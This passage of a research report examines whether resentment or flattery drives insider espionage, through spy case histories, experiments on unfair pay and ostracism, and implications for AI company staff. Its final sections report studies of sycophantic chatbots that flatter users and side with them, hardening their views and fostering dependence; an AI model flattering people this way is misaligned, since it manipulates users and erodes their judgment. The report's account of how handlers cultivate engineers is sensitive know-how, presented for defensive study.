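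Irvin, Charney's co-author on the earlier article, takes their point about money and ideology further and calls such motives mere vehicles for restoring self-esteem. Irvin compares this to speeding, which people do because they want to arrive sooner or enjoy the risk, not simply because they have a car.

The theory's weak point is that it treats failure as "privately defined". If only the spy can say whether he felt like a failure, no outsider can show that he didn't. Charney and Irvin's complaint that MICE fits almost any spy applies at least as well to their own theory. Irvin concedes that disappointment is universal among people with security clearances and asks why only a few respond by spying, which the theory does not yet explain.

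Even if Charney is right, a sense of failure is different from a grievance. Irvin notes that a person may blame his failure on himself, someone else, a group or his employer. Only blaming the employer counts as disgruntlement at work. A man who blames himself will probably care little if a stranger criticizes his boss, but he may be very glad to hear that he is brilliant. On this theory, praise should work on more people than sympathy does, including some whose employers have treated them well.

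Charney and Wilder also disagree about how psychologically normal spies are. NOIR, the project that promotes Charney's ideas, describes most spies as essentially normal people who made very poor choices in particular circumstances. In CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*, Charney describes a "perfect storm" in which a sense of failure coincides with other badly timed events. Wilder thinks personality problems are essential to someone becoming a spy.

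Both positions draw on Hanssen. A psychological evaluation for the government's damage assessment found psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent features in him. Charney, who worked for Hanssen's defence and met him regularly, drew partly on his case for a theory in which personality disorder is not the main cause of spying. Because specialists can reach such different conclusions about the same man, their interviews are more useful for suggesting motives than for measuring them.

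### Why the counts and the interviews disagree

PERSEREC's coders found resentment in 28 percent of spies and recognition-seeking in 13 percent. Charney and Irvin found damaged self-esteem in practically all of them.

The findings differ partly because coders look for a spy's immediate reason and psychiatrists look for a deeper one. Any coder would record money as Aldrich Ames's motive, and his debts explain why he needed cash in 1985. But Herbig also quotes a later interview in which Ames said he did it because of what the money said about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." If he was sincere, that may explain why he found being in debt so hard to bear. The coder and the psychiatrist could both be right about him.

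The choice of sources also affects which motives a study finds. A payment leaves a bank record that a prosecutor will describe in court, but a feeling of failure leaves evidence only if the person told a friend or kept a diary. Press cuttings therefore probably understate pride and resentment, especially when the spy hid them.

Prison interviews can overstate grievance, because a spy may prefer to be remembered as hurt rather than greedy. Nicholson wrote from prison that greed had never motivated him. While serving his sentence, however, he sent his son to collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials, which he called a pension.

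Herbig thinks the best evidence of motive dates from the time of the crime, and Hanssen's letters to his Russian handlers are among the best examples. In March 2000 he complained that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them and received only silence. "I hate silence," he wrote. The letters show how much he had come to depend on people who valued him, but by then more than 20 years had passed since he first spied, so they are better evidence of why he kept spying than of why he began.

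Accounts of why Hanssen started spying vary. After his arrest, he said that he had read FBI files on Russian agents, found their methods amateurish and wondered whether he could do better. Wilder reports that Hanssen's family was so short of money in New York that his wife once broke into the children's piggy banks. ASIS International stresses his feeling that the FBI had overlooked him. Each of these explanations is plausible. Flattery from a handler clearly doesn't explain why he started, because he made the first approach by letter and refused to tell the Russians who he was.

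People inside intelligence agencies have their own beliefs about why people spy, which may influence what they notice. After Ames's arrest, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees about security. Wilder reports that they considered emotional vulnerabilities the greatest, including anger that leads to a need for revenge, loneliness, and feeling unrecognised and unrewarded. They ranked stress from debt, work or psychological problems third, behind drug abuse and illicit sex. In Herbig's data, debt is the most common problem. The employees may have understood something about their colleagues that press reports miss, but they had also just lived through a notorious case and may have been repeating their security training.

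### Who is missing from the files

All these studies cover only spies who were caught or identified, which probably affects the results. Many volunteers phone or walk into embassies, even though the FBI is widely known to watch the likely ones. Of those who began spying since 1990, 28 percent never managed to pass anything on. Spies cultivated by a professional handler have less reason to take such risks. The true share of spies recruited by foreign services is therefore probably higher than a quarter, though nobody knows by how much.

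Resentful spies may also be easier to catch, because angry people attract attention. If so, resentment is more common among convicted spies than among spies in general. But Charney says that insider spies almost always come to light because someone from the other side brings information about them. A defector who has seen a list of sources will expose the contented spies along with the resentful ones. In Herbig's figures, however, surveillance makes up 36 percent of the known methods of detection since 1990, and tips make up 22 percent. These figures are uncertain because the authorities often hide how they caught someone, and Herbig warns that some of the published explanations may even be doctored.

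Wilder responds to the concern about uncaught spies by noting that many imprisoned spies had been certain they were too skilled to be caught. This is a good point about overconfidence, but it isn't evidence about the spies who were skilled enough to avoid being caught.

A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Herbig can compare the spies' education with census figures, but no such figures exist for resentment, so nobody can say whether 30 percent is high. In the interview studies, neither Charney nor Wilder reports asking loyal officers of the same age and rank whether they, too, felt like failures. Wilder says that too few spies have been arrested to predict statistically who will become one, and that many people show the usual warning signs but never spy, which matters for screening.

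Few of these spies had jobs like those at an AI company. Most worked for the government or its contractors, and only one of the 209 is coded as a case of economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign state. An intelligence officer who betrays his agency usually betrays his country too, so patriotism may hold him back even when he hates his boss. A researcher who tells a foreign acquaintance about a company's unpublished training method may not think of it as betraying a country, and loyalty to the employer may then matter more. If so, resentment could be more dangerous in private companies than these files suggest, but they include too few company employees to test this. PERSEREC (2019) later widened its research to all publicly known cases of people deliberately removing Defense Department resources without authorisation, whatever their classification, but this would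 still exclude most of an AI company's secrets.

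## Engineers and scientists recruited through resentment or praise

Case histories sometimes show whether the resentment, the approach or the flattery came first, which counts of spies' motives do not. The five people described here resemble AI researchers in one important respect, because outsiders wanted them for their technical knowledge. Two worked for the Soviet state, one for a maker of wind turbine controls, one for American weapons laboratories and one for a manufacturer of jet engines.

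### Vladimir Vetrov

Vetrov trained as an engineer and became a KGB officer. In Moscow he worked for the KGB's Directorate T, which collected foreign technology. He assessed what its officers had stolen and prepared files for the officials who approved new operations.

Vetrov's complaints were about his career. Patrick Ferrand, the French military attaché who handled him, gives his account in *L'affaire Farewell selon le Colonel Patrick Ferrand* (2021), published by AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans. According to Ferrand, the KGB recalled Vetrov early from a posting in Canada, apparently over some misconduct and probably also because a well-connected colleague wanted the job. His new post in Moscow was so sensitive that he had no chance of working abroad again. He noticed serious faults in how the Soviet system collected technology and wrote a report proposing changes,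 but his superiors ignored it.

France had tried to recruit him years before, without success. While serving in Paris, Vetrov had drunk too much and crashed his car, and Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF, helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. The two became friends. Prévost also worked with the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service, according to Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*. In 1980, about ten years after the crash, Vetrov got in touch with Prévost and offered to spy. (Ferrand puts the offer in 1981.)

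Friendship had not been enough to recruit Vetrov in Paris, but it gave him someone to turn to once his career had stalled. This sequence fits Heuer's four conditions well, since Vetrov had the opportunity before he had a motive. But much else had changed in those ten years, including his view of the Soviet Union.

The French seem to have offered him very little. Oleson writes that he never asked for money or a new life in the West. His handler gave him alcohol, which he shared with acquaintances in Moscow, and, more importantly, company. AASSDN describes a man who had seen how people lived in the West, had to pretend to his colleagues that he had noticed nothing, and finally found friends he could talk to openly. That sounds more like sympathy than praise, though the account comes from his handler, Ferrand, who clearly admired him.

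In roughly a year, Vetrov passed on about 4,000 documents and the names of more than 200 KGB officers who were collecting technology abroad. The documents showed that the Soviet Union had obtained between two thirds and three quarters of the items on its list of wanted technology. The CIA used the list to plant faulty computer chips and misleading designs for Soviet collectors to steal.

Accounts of his other motives conflict. Gus Weiss, a White House official who read the documents and proposed the planting operation, states without elaboration in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov volunteered for ideological reasons. Oleson thinks Vetrov acted out of frustration with the Soviet system and "maybe, a personal grudge"; one DST officer believed the grudge was about promotion. Ferrand adds a fear of nuclear war. Sergei Kostin, a Russian journalist who wrote a book on the case, found nothing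 in Vetrov's behaviour to suggest that he secretly opposed communism, and reported that people who had known him laughed at the idea.

Most of these narrators had a reason to prefer their version. Western officials wanted to believe that a man of principle had helped them, while the KGB preferred to blame its losses on a drunk with a grudge. The recall and the ignored report make resentment a plausible part of the explanation, but nothing in these accounts comes from a letter or diary that Vetrov wrote at the time.

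### Adolf Tolkachev

Tolkachev's case is much better documented, because *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on CIA files and quotes his notes to the agency. Tolkachev was a leading systems designer at a Moscow institute that developed radar for military aircraft.

He had no known quarrel with the institute. He earned about 350 roubles a month, including a bonus for secret work, when the average Soviet salary was about 120, and he occasionally received awards for inventions. He was angry at the state, which had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp. He called himself "a dissident at heart". He had considered posting leaflets but decided they would achieve nothing, and contact with known dissidents was too dangerous for a man with a top secret clearance. So he chose to give the Americans what he knew.

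Tolkachev made all the early approaches himself. In January 1977 he walked up to a car with American plates at a Moscow petrol station and dropped a note on the seat. The driver happened to be the CIA's local chief. The CIA did not answer because it feared he was a "dangle", a false volunteer working for the KGB. He tried six more times over the next 14 months, adding technical details to prove his worth. Once he stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each showing a digit of his phone number. In his last note he wrote that he would give up if this attempt failed too, and a CIA officer telephoned him four days later.

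Nobody flattered Tolkachev into spying. For more than a year, the CIA did not respond to him. His wish for recognition appeared later, during a long argument about pay. In April 1979 he complained that the agency had not properly compensated him for a year and a half of "lonely efforts to break down the wall of distrust". He explained that he saw payment above all as "the evaluation of the significance and the importance of my work". When the CIA approved almost $100,000, he replied that by six figures he had meant six zeroes.

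That December he backed down, admitting that his demands had been unrealistic. He said he had made them to be sure of appropriate recognition. He accepted more than 100,000 roubles but said he did not really need the money and would just store it, and he asked for none at the next meeting. By May 1980 the CIA had agreed to pay him a salary equal to the US president's for his work in 1979, and more for each later year. Most of it would be held in an account that he could draw on if he ever left the Soviet Union.

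Tolkachev's conduct supports what he said about wanting recognition. He turned down cash he could have had and proposed giving some of his pay to the families of persecuted dissidents. His conduct matters because someone bargaining for millions might find it more dignified to talk about recognition, and a CIA author has reason to present the agency's best source as a man above greed. Press reports of the sums involved would not have shown his wish for recognition.

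Royden records only one complaint from Tolkachev about lack of credit, and it was aimed at the CIA. Recognition therefore mattered for keeping him content, but his case doesn't show whether praise would have recruited him. He was worth keeping because he handed over hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes over the years, and military users said in 1979 that his information had already saved them up to five years of research and development.

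A more obvious case of workplace resentment ended the operation. The CIA had told Edward Lee Howard about Tolkachev while training him for a posting to Moscow, then fired him for security breaches before he went there. The Cipher Brief's *CIA's Most Valuable Spy* calls Howard resentful and names him as the person who gave Tolkachev's identity to the KGB. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

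### Dejan Karabasevic

Of the five, Karabasevic most resembles an AI company employee. He was a software engineer in Klagenfurt, Austria, at a subsidiary of American Superconductor (AMSC), which made control systems for wind turbines. His recruiter was a company rather than an intelligence service. The company, Sinovel, was a partly state-owned Chinese turbine maker and AMSC's largest customer.

His grievance was his loss of status at work. IPWatchdog (2018) reports that AMSC had recently demoted him from its design group. His lawyer more mildly described him as unhappy about a change in his responsibilities, according to North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*. Prosecutors later showed the jury a Skype message from the months before he resigned, which KPBS's *It Was A Company With A Lot Of Promise* (2018) quotes. He wrote that he felt "like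 a loser", but that the people laughing now would stop when he left.

He wasn't trying to influence a court when he wrote this, and it resembles the sense of failure that Charney puts at the root of spying. But he may have written it after the recruitment began. Court documents show that Sinovel began recruiting him in 2010, according to *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, Bloomberg, 2012). In December of that year he sent Sinovel his employment contract to review, and by January 2011 the company was looking for a flat for him in Beijing. He resigned in March. If he wrote the message that winter, he already had a richer employer waiting, which might explain why he was so sure that his humiliation was temporary.

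Sinovel seems to have approached Karabasevic first. According to trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, two Sinovel employees persuaded him to leave AMSC, join their company and steal the source code. Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel* reports that he had travelled to China since 2006 and had already grown close to Sinovel's staff.

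Sinovel offered the engineer mostly money. In a locked closet in the Beijing flat, investigators found a six-year contract worth $1.7 million, signed by Sinovel's president, that would have roughly doubled the engineer's salary. Investigators also recovered hundreds of messages, but the press accounts do not quote anyone at Sinovel praising his talent or sympathising over the demotion. Such a contract is flattering in itself, especially to a man who thinks his colleagues are laughing at him. But it would also tempt a happy engineer, so we can't tell from this case how much the grievance added.

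On 7 March 2011 Karabasevic secretly copied the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin. In May he spent five days in a Beijing flat adapting it so that Sinovel could upgrade its turbines without paying AMSC. A US court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. Karabasevic confessed and received a year in jail in Austria. Sinovel denied buying any secrets, but a jury in Wisconsin convicted it in 2018.

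IPWatchdog advises employers to be careful about what access people keep after resigning, since AMSC let Karabasevic keep his while it looked for a replacement. The advice is sound, but it would have come too late here, because Riley and Vance report that he gave notice at the end of March, about three weeks after the download. To act in time, a manager would have had to notice during the winter that Karabasevic, one of the company's most valuable programmers, felt like a failure.

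### Invitations to speak

Two further cases involve flattery, or at least professional esteem, and no known grievance.

Peter Lee was an American physicist who worked on laser fusion at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. In December 1997 he pleaded guilty to revealing classified information on a visit to China in 1985 and to lying about a later trip. He said he wanted to help Chinese colleagues and raise his standing among them.

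In 1985 a Chinese scientist came to Lee's hotel room in Beijing, told him that China was a poor country, and asked for his help with questions about the tiny hollow capsules that physicists use with lasers to imitate a nuclear explosion. Lee knew the questions touched on secret work, but he answered them and explained the subject to a larger group the next day. The US government later declassified much of the information. In 1997 he lectured in Beijing again, this time on detecting submarines by radar, and told his employer that the trip was a holiday.

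Lee is not known to have received any payment apart from travel expenses. He seems to have wanted to be useful and admired, and speaking to specialists let him be both. It is less clear that anyone recruited him. Scientists ask each other questions all the time, and Lee may have thought of himself as a generous colleague rather than a source. He disclosed everything from memory, without copying files or breaking into anything.

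The engineer at GE Aviation, whom prosecutors did not charge, had even less of a grievance. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited him to give a talk on his field, the composite materials used in jet engines. He went, and his hosts paid his travel costs and a fee of $3,500. There he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who introduced himself as an official of a local association for promoting science.

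According to US prosecutors, this was Xu's usual method. He picked out experts at leading aviation companies and often brought them to China by inviting them to lecture. The invitation treats the guest as an authority and asks for nothing improper, a form of cultivation familiar to any researcher.

The FBI approached the engineer later that year, and he continued the correspondence under the FBI's direction with GE's help. Xu asked for increasingly sensitive material, including a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he travelled to Belgium expecting to meet the engineer. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

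In this case, an intelligence service honoured its target before asking for secrets. The invitation brought the engineer to Nanjing and started a correspondence, but because the FBI stepped in, nobody can say whether he would have given Xu anything important. The fee and the free trip may have attracted him as much as the honour did.

In a recent case outside engineering, David Slater, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel working as a civilian at Strategic Command, sent classified information about the war in Ukraine to someone on a dating site who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman. Liman and Beck report in the newsletter Court Watch that he boasted about his job to impress her. She told him that he had been the first to give her a piece of news and called him her "secret informant love". Their account mentions no complaint about work, and affection and praise are impossible to separate in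 this case.

### Appeals to unhappy officials

Intelligence services seem to believe that unhappy staff are worth looking for. In 2025, as the US government dismissed large numbers of federal employees, CNN reported that, according to US intelligence, Russia and China had told their services to target the disgruntled ones. One source said that these countries thought potential recruits "are at their most vulnerable right now". Liman and Beck write that the targets included people who had put an "open to work" banner on their LinkedIn profiles.

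Such a banner shows that someone needs a job, but it is a poor sign of resentment. People who have just lost their income may accept a stranger's consulting fee whether or not they are angry at their old employer. The fake companies that turned up that year are also weak evidence of recruitment through resentment. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found a network of supposed consulting and recruitment firms with links to China that advertised for dismissed federal workers. The firms offered paid work, and nobody showed that they had recruited anyone.

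In a video summarised by the law firm Steptoe, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division explains that foreign officers now approach Americans through online consulting companies and invented personas. They first commission a harmless research paper and later ask for confidential material, which is the gradual commitment that Burkett describes. The FBI's description of this method does not mention resentment.

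American agencies appeal to resentment more openly. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FBI bought online advertisements aimed at people in and around the Russian embassy in Washington. It quoted Vladimir Putin's words "Speak plainly", from a meeting at which he had publicly rebuked the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the FBI was ready to listen. The quotation reminded Russian officials how their president treated senior people like them.

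The CIA did something similar in May 2025 with two short films in Mandarin. One showed a senior Communist Party official who watches colleagues disappear in purges and fears for his family. The other followed a junior official who works hard while his superiors enjoy the rewards, a grievance about credit and fairness that an overlooked employee anywhere would understand.

A service that pays for such appeals must think they might help, but this is weak evidence that they do, because an advertisement costs little and a single good source would justify the expense even if everyone else ignored it. A CIA official told Reuters in 2025 that the agency would not be making more films if the earlier ones were not working. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and the agency would want Beijing to worry about the films even if they weren't working.

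If the appeals work, hurt feelings may not be the only reason, because the CIA also publishes instructions for contacting it safely. Tolkachev was determined to spy, but it still took him 14 months to get an answer. A secure way to make contact would have mattered far more to someone like him than a sympathetic film.

Resentment may matter more in some countries than in others. A review of *The Spy in the Archive* on the CIA's website contrasts Americans, who can vent their anger on social media and at elections, with citizens of authoritarian states, who have no legal way to express opposition. Tolkachev's abandoned plan to distribute leaflets fits this argument. An AI researcher in a democracy can usually resign, complain publicly or join a competitor. Yet Karabasevic was also free to change jobs, and he took the source code with him when he did.

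Public channels do not stop everyone either. American prosecutors accuse Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, of offering classified material to a foreign government, reportedly Germany's, because he disagreed with the Trump administration's values. If the charge is true, he volunteered without anyone having courted him.

### Common features and missing cases

All five had skills that few people around them could fully appreciate and that the other side valued highly. Four already had a friendly or professional connection to the people who wanted their knowledge, or gained one through an invitation. Tolkachev had no such connection and had to search the streets for diplomatic cars. An outsider who offers recognition to technical staff is therefore likely to be a customer, a conference host or a fellow specialist, whose admiration matters more because they understand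 the work.

Of the five, only Vetrov and Karabasevic had a recorded complaint about their employer. Vetrov volunteered, and Karabasevic was offered twice his salary. None of the five cases is a clear example of a handler using sympathy alone to turn a disgruntled employee into a spy.

Even this overstates how common such cases are, because these five are well known partly for the pride and disappointment in them. Most recent American prosecutions are less dramatic, and examples of greed are just as easy to find. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, sold secrets to a contact probably based in China for $42,000 and joked that he needed to get his other BMW back. Liman and Beck report that two sailors, Jinchao Wei and Wenheng Zhao, received less than $30,000 between them.

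Failed approaches are also missing from the public record. Xu's invitation to the GE engineer is public because it led to a trial. Nobody outside Chinese intelligence knows how many other engineers gave a talk, took the fee and went home, or how many deleted the invitation. Without those numbers, a success is little evidence of how well the method works.

In hindsight, a bitter Skype message looks like a clue to who took AMSC's code, but plenty of engineers have sent a friend a message like that after a bad year. The company's later history offers a rough comparison. After the theft, AMSC cut almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, and its employees' stock options became worthless. A former manager told KPBS that there was "an awful lot of concern, anger". Many of these people presumably blamed Sinovel more than AMSC, and most had no access to the source code. Still, hundreds of them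 had lost far more than Karabasevic had in his demotion, and accounts of the case do not mention a second thief.

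## Experiments on unfair treatment, exclusion and flattery

The AMSC employees who lost their jobs and didn't steal anything are an accidental comparison group. Experimenters can make a better one by treating some people worse than others and recording what each group does. No ethics board would let them test whether mistreated employees become spies, so they have studied narrower questions, such as whether underpaid workers steal and whether people are more receptive to a recruiter after others have ignored them.

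### Unfair pay and theft

The best-known field study is *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990). It followed three factories in the American Midwest where one company made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of the factories instead of laying people off. The third did not depend on those contracts and kept full pay.

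Greenberg chose at random which of the two affected factories would get a good explanation. At Plant A, the company president apologised repeatedly, showed charts of the company's finances and answered questions for about an hour. At Plant B, a vice president announced the cut, offered to take one or two questions and left to catch a plane. Every week, staff from headquarters calculated what share of the tools and supplies had disappeared without a legitimate reason.

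| | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cut | 15% | 15% | none |
| Meeting about the cut | about 90 minutes | about 15 minutes | none |
| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Losses at the three plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut. During the cut, Plant B lost more than twice as much as Plant C. The better explanation given at Plant A seems to have prevented about three fifths of the extra loss.

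Resentment can't explain all of this. More stock went missing at Plant A during the pay cut than before it, even though workers there did not say in questionnaires that they felt more unfairly paid. Some of them may have needed the money. But Plant B's workers had lost the same share of their pay, so the difference between the two plants probably reflects how the company treated the workers at each.

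The design has a serious weakness, which Greenberg acknowledges. With only one factory per treatment, a local difference, such as a more relaxed attitude to stealing at Plant B, could have produced the result. The president and vice president also differed in rank, sincerity and how much they explained, so it's unclear which of these mattered. Because the theft figures cover whole factories, they don't show whether the angriest workers were the thieves. Many of the angriest may have left, since nearly a quarter of Plant B's workforce resigned during the pay cut.

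Greenberg's follow-up, *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993), took place in a laboratory, so differences between factories can't explain its result. Greenberg varied the explanation that individual students received for their pay. Those who got a curt and uninformative explanation were more likely to take more money than they were due, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, a short summary for psychology students.

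Other research suggests that how an employer makes decisions may matter more than the decisions themselves. Both are part of organisational justice, which is how fair employees think outcomes, procedures and personal treatment are at work. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem. Staff who thought procedures were unfair reported seeing more theft, but neither the fairness of pay nor job satisfaction predicted how much theft staff reported. *The Green-Eyed Monster Strikes Back* (Wilkin, 2011) also notes that unfair outcomes do not consistently predict theft.

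Comparisons with colleagues also matter. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes an experiment in which some participants earned 5 cents for each answer they reported as correct and others earned 25 cents. When participants knew both rates, the low-paid group cheated more often, although each lie earned them less. Researchers can make a similar comparison using an author list, which shows who got credit and in what order.

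Many people with a strong sense of injustice never break the rules. In interviews published in 1987, sixteen retired garment workers described problems with every aspect of their jobs. They had mostly put up with these problems or taken them to the boss or the union, and even the most aggrieved had rarely stolen or cheated. The union had done much to make procedures fair, and it gave workers somewhere to take a complaint.

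As evidence about espionage, these studies show at most that a grievance can make people less honest in everyday matters. A slight that leads someone to steal a tool may be far too weak to lead them to spy. The finding most likely to apply to an AI company is that a respectful explanation helps, because this does not depend on what the angry employee might otherwise have done.

### Exclusion and interest in extreme groups

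Psychologists usually study exclusion with an online game called Cyberball. The participant believes that two other people are playing, but a computer controls both. Some participants get the ball a couple of times at the start and then never again.

Even this trivial exclusion hurts. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies, with a total of 11,869 participants, and found an average effect size (*d*) of more than 1.4. This is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

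Hales and Williams (2018), in *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism*, tested whether this hurt makes people more open to extreme groups. After the game, participants met someone collecting support for a campaign to cut tuition fees by blockading the campus. Excluded participants rated themselves more open, on a ten-point scale, to attending a meeting. In a second experiment, excluded participants were also more open to joining a gang. In Neuroscience News' *Probing the Pain of Ostracism*, Hales compares them to very hungry people who will consider food they would normally refuse, and says they are only "temporarily more open".

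An earlier thesis, Hales (2014), *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups*, reports a failed replication in which participants had no personal contact with a member of the group and exclusion made no difference to their interest. Hales suggests that the effect depends on such contact, which would mean that recruiting in person can achieve something a leaflet can't. That would support what handlers believe. But Hales offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the effect may be unreliable. The thesis also found that saying they wanted to attend helped excluded participants feel better, so some may have been comforting themselves rather than planning to go.

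The experiments most similar to cultivation add a friendly stranger. *How social exclusion makes radicalism flourish* (Pfundmair, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In one, both of the other players ignored the participant in the first round of Cyberball, but one of them threw the participant the ball in the second. That player then asked the participant to fill in a questionnaire about the player's radical left-wing group. Participants especially sensitive to rejection moved further towards the group's opinions than less sensitive participants did. In a related set of experiments, the stranger was the only person who "liked" the participant's online profile. Rejection-sensitive participants became more willing to donate to the stranger's group and protest with it, though the researchers had selected only people who already shared its politics.

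These results fit the idea that someone who has been excluded will respond to a person who takes an interest in them. But Pfundmair and colleagues point out that the friendly stranger makes it harder to tell whether the exclusion itself had an effect. They also stress that people commonly hold radical beliefs without acting on them. Excluded people often respond by conforming and trying to please others, so a researcher whose colleagues ignore her may well work harder to win them back.

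Exclusion may also make people easier to persuade in general. *Ostracism increases social susceptibility* (2008) tested this by following Cyberball with standard persuasion tactics, such as making a small request before a larger one. It concluded that exclusion does have this effect, but the experiment had only 65 students, split into six groups of about 11.

Larger bodies of data show weaker links. Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, combined 75 samples totaling 30,082 people and found no significant overall association between psychological needs and violent extremism, including sympathy for it. When they separated unmet needs from strong desires, extremism had a correlation of only 0.09 with unmet needs for things like belonging and respect, and 0.21 with a strong desire for those things. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 4 percent of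 the differences in extremism between people.

This gap resembles the one between disgruntlement and recognition-seeking. If it also held for espionage, craving respect would predict spying better than lacking it. But the figures combine several needs, and a correlation can't show whether the needs or the extremism came first. Extremists also usually have a cause and comrades who admire them for serving it, while a spy has to keep the work secret from everyone except the handler.

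### Losing a high position

Many AI researchers were stars before they joined a company, so research on people who lose a high position may be more relevant to them than experiments that use a ball game. In *Falling From Great (And Not So Great) Heights*, Marr and Thau (2014) studied professional baseball players who had been through salary arbitration, in which a panel chooses between the pay a player requests and the lower figure his club offers. After losing status, high-status players performed worse, while low-status players performed as well as before. Quartz reports that the research comprised three studies and also included university students.

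Marr and Thau think the difference arises because losing status threatens the self-image of high-status people more. In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Slipping down the ladder* (Carson Marr, 2012), Marr argued that this threat temporarily weakens their self-control. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, draws the lesson that people who earned their position deserve support when they lose it, because identifying strongly with a position can make it harder to keep.

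The finding fits the CERT model's claim that losing recognition is worse than never having had it. But the research measured how well people played. A batter who loses concentration after a bad hearing has not harmed his club on purpose, and nothing in the research suggests that he would sell its signals to a rival. For an AI company, the finding directly implies that a demoted star may do worse work for a time.

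### Flattery that people see through

A handler's praise has an obvious ulterior motive, at least in hindsight, so it matters whether flattery still works on people who suspect it is insincere. Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works*, published in a marketing journal in 2010, concluded that it can. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as showing that flattery still affects people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

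Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people each discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. Such a chatbot is called sycophantic because it flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Throughout the chat, some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning, plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

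The warnings made participants trust the chatbot a little less (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18) and consider it less objective. They did not make participants feel less understood by it, and they did not significantly change participants' belief that they were in the right or their willingness to apologise.

The title somewhat overstates this result. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15. The data are compatible with either warning reducing participants' belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2. The warnings may therefore have had a small but useful effect that the study could not detect.

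If the result holds for human flatterers, telling staff that a charming stranger may have a motive could make them more suspicious but not much less susceptible. But a chatbot's user has nothing to lose by enjoying the compliment. An engineer who suspects that the stranger is a foreign intelligence officer has good reason to end the conversation. Participants in the experiment could not do that without leaving the study.

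### Sympathy and one's own side of the story

The best experimental evidence on sympathy also comes from studies of chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives in an eight-turn chat, half with a chatbot that took their side and half with one that disapproved of what they had done.

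People whose chatbot had sided with them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. In two further experiments, participants read about an imaginary quarrel and one reply to it. The gaps there were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends.

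One of these experiments is especially relevant to human recruiters. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the reply changed their view of the quarrel by about the same amount either way. It influenced them more if they thought the adviser was objective. A consultant who seems to have no stake in an employee's dispute may therefore harden the employee's view of it more than an obvious flatterer would.

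People's opinions could easily shift in these disputes. In the study's preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels with fairly low stakes. A dispute over authorship may be just as ambiguous, but the decision whether to give secret files to a foreign government is not. Refusing to apologise to a friend is also much less serious than harming one.

A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The disapproving chatbot told participants they had behaved badly, so some of the gap must be due to criticism rather than sympathy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later series of studies, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one of the studies, with 1,099 participants, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame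 the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

This weakens the case that sympathy creates grievances. Agreement may leave people surer of themselves than criticism does, but no angrier at the other party. Scranage's handler also told her whom to blame, which no experiment has reproduced.

In the longest of the later studies, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral chatbot (*d* = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with others. Their relationship with the chatbot was a weak version of the closeness that Burkett says a recruiter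 aims for.

When another 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, 55 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

These effects also appeared in people who were not lonely or unusually agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues found them no stronger in people with weaker social ties, and in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, none of the measured traits made much difference. If sympathy from humans works the same way, contented staff may be as open to it as unhappy ones. But neither team measured whether participants felt wronged at work, so this is only a hint.

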